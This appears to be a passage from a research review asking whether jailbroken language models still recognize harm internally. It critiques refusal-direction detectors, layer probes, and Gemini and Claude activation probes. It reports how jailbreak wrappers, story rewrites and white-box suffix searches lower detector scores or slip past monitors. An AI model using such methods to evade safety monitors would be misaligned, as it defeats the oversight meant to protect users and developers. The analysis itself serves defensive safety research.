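Some evidence from model internals suggests that models treat ciphers and rarely trained languages alike. Gross and colleagues compared average representations of prompts in 16 languages and ten ciphers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ciphers formed a group, and Amharic and several Indigenous languages were closer to it than German, French and Spanish were. When the researchers steered this model towards one cipher, it sometimes replied in languages such as Swahili, Welsh or Somali. The same method failed in Qwen and Gemma, and the overlap in Llama may only reflect that both kinds of text are unusual.

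Tokenizers can also split words in both kinds of text into many tokens. Qwen2.5-7B uses 8.2 tokens in Telugu for each English word in the original prompt, compared with 1.1 in Mandarin. Balani and Panda found that languages needing more tokens tended to lose more AUROC in the hard version. After they accounted for this, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. Hindi is an exception, as it uses 5.3 tokens per word but lost only 0.069 AUROC. If splitting words into more tokens does weaken the harm signal, the signal should also be weaker for ciphers that split words into single characters.

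The comparison is weakest on timing. The language studies measure hidden states at or near the end of the prompt, so they capture only what a model recognizes while reading. A model may have to write out the decoded text before it understands a cipher, whereas it can answer in Swahili without first writing out a translation. A model may also refuse encoded text just because it looks suspicious, a possibility that Wei and colleagues' tests of GPT-4 left open. A direct test would need an open-weight model that decodes reliably. Researchers could give it harmful and harmless requests in the same cipher and measure the harm signal at the end of the prompt, then again as the model writes each word.

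## What detectors built on internal signals show

If a jailbroken model still recognizes the harm in a request, a detector that reads its hidden states should flag harmful prompts that the model answers. Several groups have built such detectors, mostly as defences, and their results also test this prediction. A fair test has to count false alarms, since a detector that flags every prompt will catch every jailbreak.

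### Reading the refusal direction during an attack

Yin and colleagues built a detector from a refusal direction, as in their analysis of attention heads. At the end of the instruction, it measures how far the output of each component, such as an attention head, extends along the direction. It then standardizes the result using the component's scores on harmless prompts. It keeps only components whose scores on harmful and harmless prompts overlap by less than 0.3, and averages the m highest standardized scores z:

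Z = (sum of the m highest z) / m

The detector classifies a prompt as harmful if Z passes a threshold. Yin and colleagues call it training-free because it needs no gradient-based fitting, but they used labelled prompts to choose the components and the threshold.

They compared the detector with the models' own refusals on ten sets of prompts, each half harmful and half harmless. Their measure builds on the F1 score:

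F1 = 2 × correct flags / (2 × correct flags + false alarms + misses)

Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for harmless prompts, and 1 is perfect. In the table, the number before each arrow is for the model's refusals and the number after it is for the detector. SALAD-Bench and WildJailbreak test attacks, while ToxicChat contains messages from real users.

| Model | SALAD-Bench | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat |
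|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 0.270 → 0.976 | 0.515 → 0.886 | 0.483 → 0.645 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.415 → 0.966 | 0.552 → 0.854 | 0.423 → 0.437 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.437 → 0.985 | 0.483 → 0.907 | 0.404 → 0.666 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.887 → 0.964 | 0.888 → 0.943 | 0.584 → 0.804 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.581 → 0.649 | 0.885 → 0.880 | 0.543 → 0.788 |

The Gemma and Qwen results fit the prediction well. The detector scored 0.976, so it must have flagged most of the harmful SALAD-Bench prompts that Gemma-2B answered. The gap between that score and Gemma-2B's 0.270 is a little misleading, because a model that never refused anything would score 0.333 on a balanced set. Gemma-2B's lower score means it also refused many harmless prompts.

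Llama-2-7B fits the prediction worst, even though it is one of the two models in which Yin and colleagues found heads that keep signalling under attack. The detector was only slightly better than the model's refusals on SALAD-Bench, no better on WildJailbreak, and worse on HarmBench prompts with added attacks (0.797 against 0.832).

Yin and colleagues also compared the detector with dedicated safety classifiers. The detector in Llama-3-8B scored an average of 0.888 across all ten sets, weighted by size, compared with 0.880 for WildGuard, 0.877 for Qwen3Guard, and 0.599 and 0.666 for two versions of LlamaGuard. But WildGuard outscored the Llama-3-8B detector on all three sets of attacks. WildGuard uses only the text, so the detector may also have relied on cues in the text that the model does not associate with harm.

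The detector's weakest results were on ordinary conversation and on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. In Gemma-27B, it scored 0.437 on ToxicChat, not far above the 0.333 it would score by flagging nothing. In Llama-3-8B, it flagged 58% of the harmless prompts in a hard version of OR-Bench, compared with the 67% that the model itself refused.

Averaging only the highest scores also makes the detector sensitive to wrappers. An attack can suppress many components without lowering Z much if it raises others, and Yin and colleagues had found that wrapper text strongly activates some heads. To see which words mattered, they divided the score among the tokens of one role-play prompt, which asked for the script of a copyrighted film. Words naming the film and the script raised the score in all three models they show, so the detector did respond to the request in this example. Words from the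 fictional scene raised the score in some cases and lowered it in others. But "movie" and "script" are harmless words, and running the detector on the same request without its harmful aim would show whether they raise the score there too.

### Probes at every layer

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) trained a separate probe, a small neural network with 100 hidden units, on the last token's hidden state at every layer. They then chose five to eight layers whose probes worked well but responded differently to altered prompts, and trained one classifier on the joined hidden states from those layers. They call this detector Sentinel, which is also the name of Weng and colleagues' method for adding reminders to prompts.

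The study lists seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters but reports detection scores for only six, the largest of which has 8 billion. The 72-billion-parameter model appears only in a table of computing requirements.

Liu and colleagues report that harmful and harmless prompts are easiest to separate about 50% to 70% of the way through the network, and that later layers weaken or override the signal. Their results for unaltered prompts show no such decline. In Qwen3-4B, the AUROC jumped at the first layer and was nearly perfect in the deepest ones. The decline appeared when they added text, such as a sentence describing the content as fictional. When that sentence came before the harmful text, probes in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B usually detected the harmful text in early layers and missed it in late ones. When it came after, detection declined most in the middle layers.

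Part of this difference may arise because the probes read the last token, which only an added ending can change. Liu and colleagues used cosine distance, averaged over layers, to measure how far the hidden states moved. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average was 0.47 for added endings and 0.09 for added openings. They interpret this as a difference between disruptive and stealthy attacks, but much of it could come from the changed last token.

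In their most direct test of the prediction, wrappers that changed the meaning or setting of a prompt reduced refusals by 41% but reduced the performance of probes in the middle layers by only 6%.

It is doubtful that this signal represents harm. The harmful training examples were 1,000 captions of sexually explicit images, and the harmless ones were 1,000 short, cheerful descriptions of home life. A probe can separate these by topic or tone, which would explain why it succeeds after a single layer. In addition, three of the test sets consist of prompts for image generators, so they provide little evidence about requests for dangerous information.

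On those three sets, the fused detector was 88% to 99.5% accurate and raised no false alarms. On a set called Labelled, which includes tweets and other texts, it was about 84% accurate for all six models. The published precision and recall imply that about 84% of these texts were harmful, so flagging every text would have been just as accurate. They also imply that the detector flagged more than 90% of the harmless texts.

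A detector that flagged anything unlike a description of home life could produce most of these results. It would catch the image prompts, and it would avoid false alarms if the harmless texts in those tests resembled the training data. The tested detector's 97% accuracy in distinguishing harmful from harmless multi-turn conversations is harder to explain this way, unless most of the conversations were harmful.

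The detector did better on a set of 5,000 jailbreak prompts, with 91% accuracy compared with 72% for Zhang and colleagues' detector. However, Liu and colleagues also give 91% as the share of prompts flagged. Accuracy would equal the share flagged if the set contained only jailbreaks, in which case the test did not measure false alarms.

### Attacks designed to evade the detector

Liu and colleagues claim more than 94% detection accuracy under adaptive attack, but their white-box experiments do not support that figure. In these tests, the attacker knew the detector's weights and searched for a suffix that would push the detector's score below the threshold. The search always succeeded against a probe on a single layer, taking 13 steps on average. It succeeded up to 58% of the time within 500 steps against the fused detector.

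Combining layers clearly helped. Liu and colleagues found that changes that lowered the score in early layers often raised it in deeper ones, so the search had no single direction to follow. They also tried an attack that had to keep the hidden states close to those of a refused prompt, which consistently failed. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a real attacker has no reason to accept that restriction.

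The search optimized suffixes only to lower the detector's score, so a successful suffix did not necessarily make the model give a harmful answer. But suffixes could stop this detector from picking up the signal without changing the request, so a low score may not mean that the model's recognition of harm has weakened.

Liu and colleagues treat a high AUROC as a sign that the classes are separable, "without claiming that these features are causally used during generation". Their conclusion that late layers override an intact safety signal is a causal claim, but they did not restore the signal to see whether refusals returned.

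### Million-token prompts on Gemini

Google has put activation probes into public versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their harmless data included hard negatives, such as questions about past security incidents and requests to check code for vulnerabilities.

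The long test inputs were mostly computer code, and the harmless examples averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came before, after or between collections of code. The researchers had trained most of the probes only on short inputs. The table shows error rates for four of these probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the text.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Short hard negatives flagged |
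|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 17.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% |

The linear probe fails on long inputs because it averages the scores of all tokens. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score +5 and 899,900 tokens of code score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for code alone. This failure therefore doesn't show whether the model recognized the request.

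Taking the highest token scores avoids this problem but creates another, since every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. The version that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It calculates a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result:

prompt score = max over windows of (sum of α_j v_j) / (sum of α_j)

In this formula for one of the probe's ten heads, v_j is a token's harm score and α_j is the weight the probe gives it. This version missed only 3% of the long attacks, which shows that the hidden states contained the information the averaging probes had failed to detect. But the highest-scoring window may be inside the request, so the result does not show that the information reaches the end of the prompt.

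The selected probe did much worse on requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories. It missed 42% of these, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text, missed 21%. The researchers kept only rewritten prompts that still led to a harmful response, so the rewriting had not made them harmless. As with ReNeLLM, the information about harm may have weakened or only changed form.

Combining a probe with a language model worked better than either alone, although the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts, to the language model. Training a probe directly on long inputs also worked, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

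### Probes on Claude's activations

Anthropic uses a similar two-stage design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe uses the hidden states from all of Claude's layers at once, as Claude processes the prompt and writes the reply. The system smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd token doesn't raise an alarm.

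The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to jailbreak protected models. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations in a public collection. About 1.4% of the attacks still succeeded, and more succeeded whenever the probe used fewer layers. The probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests. The test cut conversations to 20,000 tokens, so it does not show how the probe handles inputs as long as those in the Gemini study.

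These attacks were a fixed collection, and the people who wrote them were not trying to defeat this probe. An earlier Anthropic post on reusing activations cautioned that such results need adaptive testing before anyone relies on them. Cunningham and colleagues ran such a test on the complete system. In about 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The system also includes a second classifier, so this result cannot be attributed to the probe alone.

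The probe and the Haiku classifier tended to make different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. Two text classifiers agreed with each other more closely. The hidden states may therefore provide information that the text classifiers do not extract. The different mistakes could also arise because a linear probe and a fine-tuned language model are very different kinds of classifier.

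Anthropic's post about the system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says the probe detects activation patterns that mean something like "this seems harmful" before Claude has formulated a response. The published tests do not show whether detection happens that early, because they count an attack as stopped if the system flags it at any point. The probe may sometimes react to the harmful answer instead of the request, in which case Claude may have recognized the harm only after it had begun to comply.

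In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe had escalated, so the probe's alarms alone are very weak evidence of harm in ordinary use. Cunningham and colleagues intended the system to work this way, since a false alarm from the probe only adds some computation.

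Anthropic still uses this kind of monitoring on newer Claude models. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes probes that monitor for cyber misuse. False alarms remain a problem for Anthropic's safeguards as a whole. When it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests. Fable 5.1 had fewer false alarms than Fable 5 at launch, according to Anthropic, but its safeguards still intervened more readily than those of Claude Opus 5.

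### The same requests with and without a wrapper

Kramár and colleagues tested known jailbreaks by applying published methods to the same short requests they had used in plain form. Comparing the two versions helps show whether detectors respond to harm or to the style of an attack.

| Probe | Plain requests missed | Same requests missed in jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 2.4% |
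| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 70.5% |

The two attention probes caught the requests more often in a jailbreak than on their own. The harmful aim was the same, so the wrapper must have contributed to the higher catch rate. It may have looked suspicious, or it may have given the window probe more text in which to find a high score. The linear probe caught the requests less often in a jailbreak and missed most of them. All three probes read hidden states from the same layer, so a catch rate depends heavily on the detector and is a poor measure of how well the model recognizes harm.

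When a detector catches a jailbreak that the model answers, the model's hidden states must contain information that separates that jailbreak from the harmless prompts in the test. But that information may reflect the attack's style rather than the harm in the request, and the model may not use it.

A probe that flags jailbreaks may be responding to the harmful request or only to the way the prompt is written. For a company trying to block attacks, the difference matters mainly when innocent users write in a similar way, as novelists and security researchers might. But it determines whether the probe is evidence that the model recognizes harm. Kramár and colleagues could test which of the two their probes detect by applying the same jailbreak methods to their harmless security questions.
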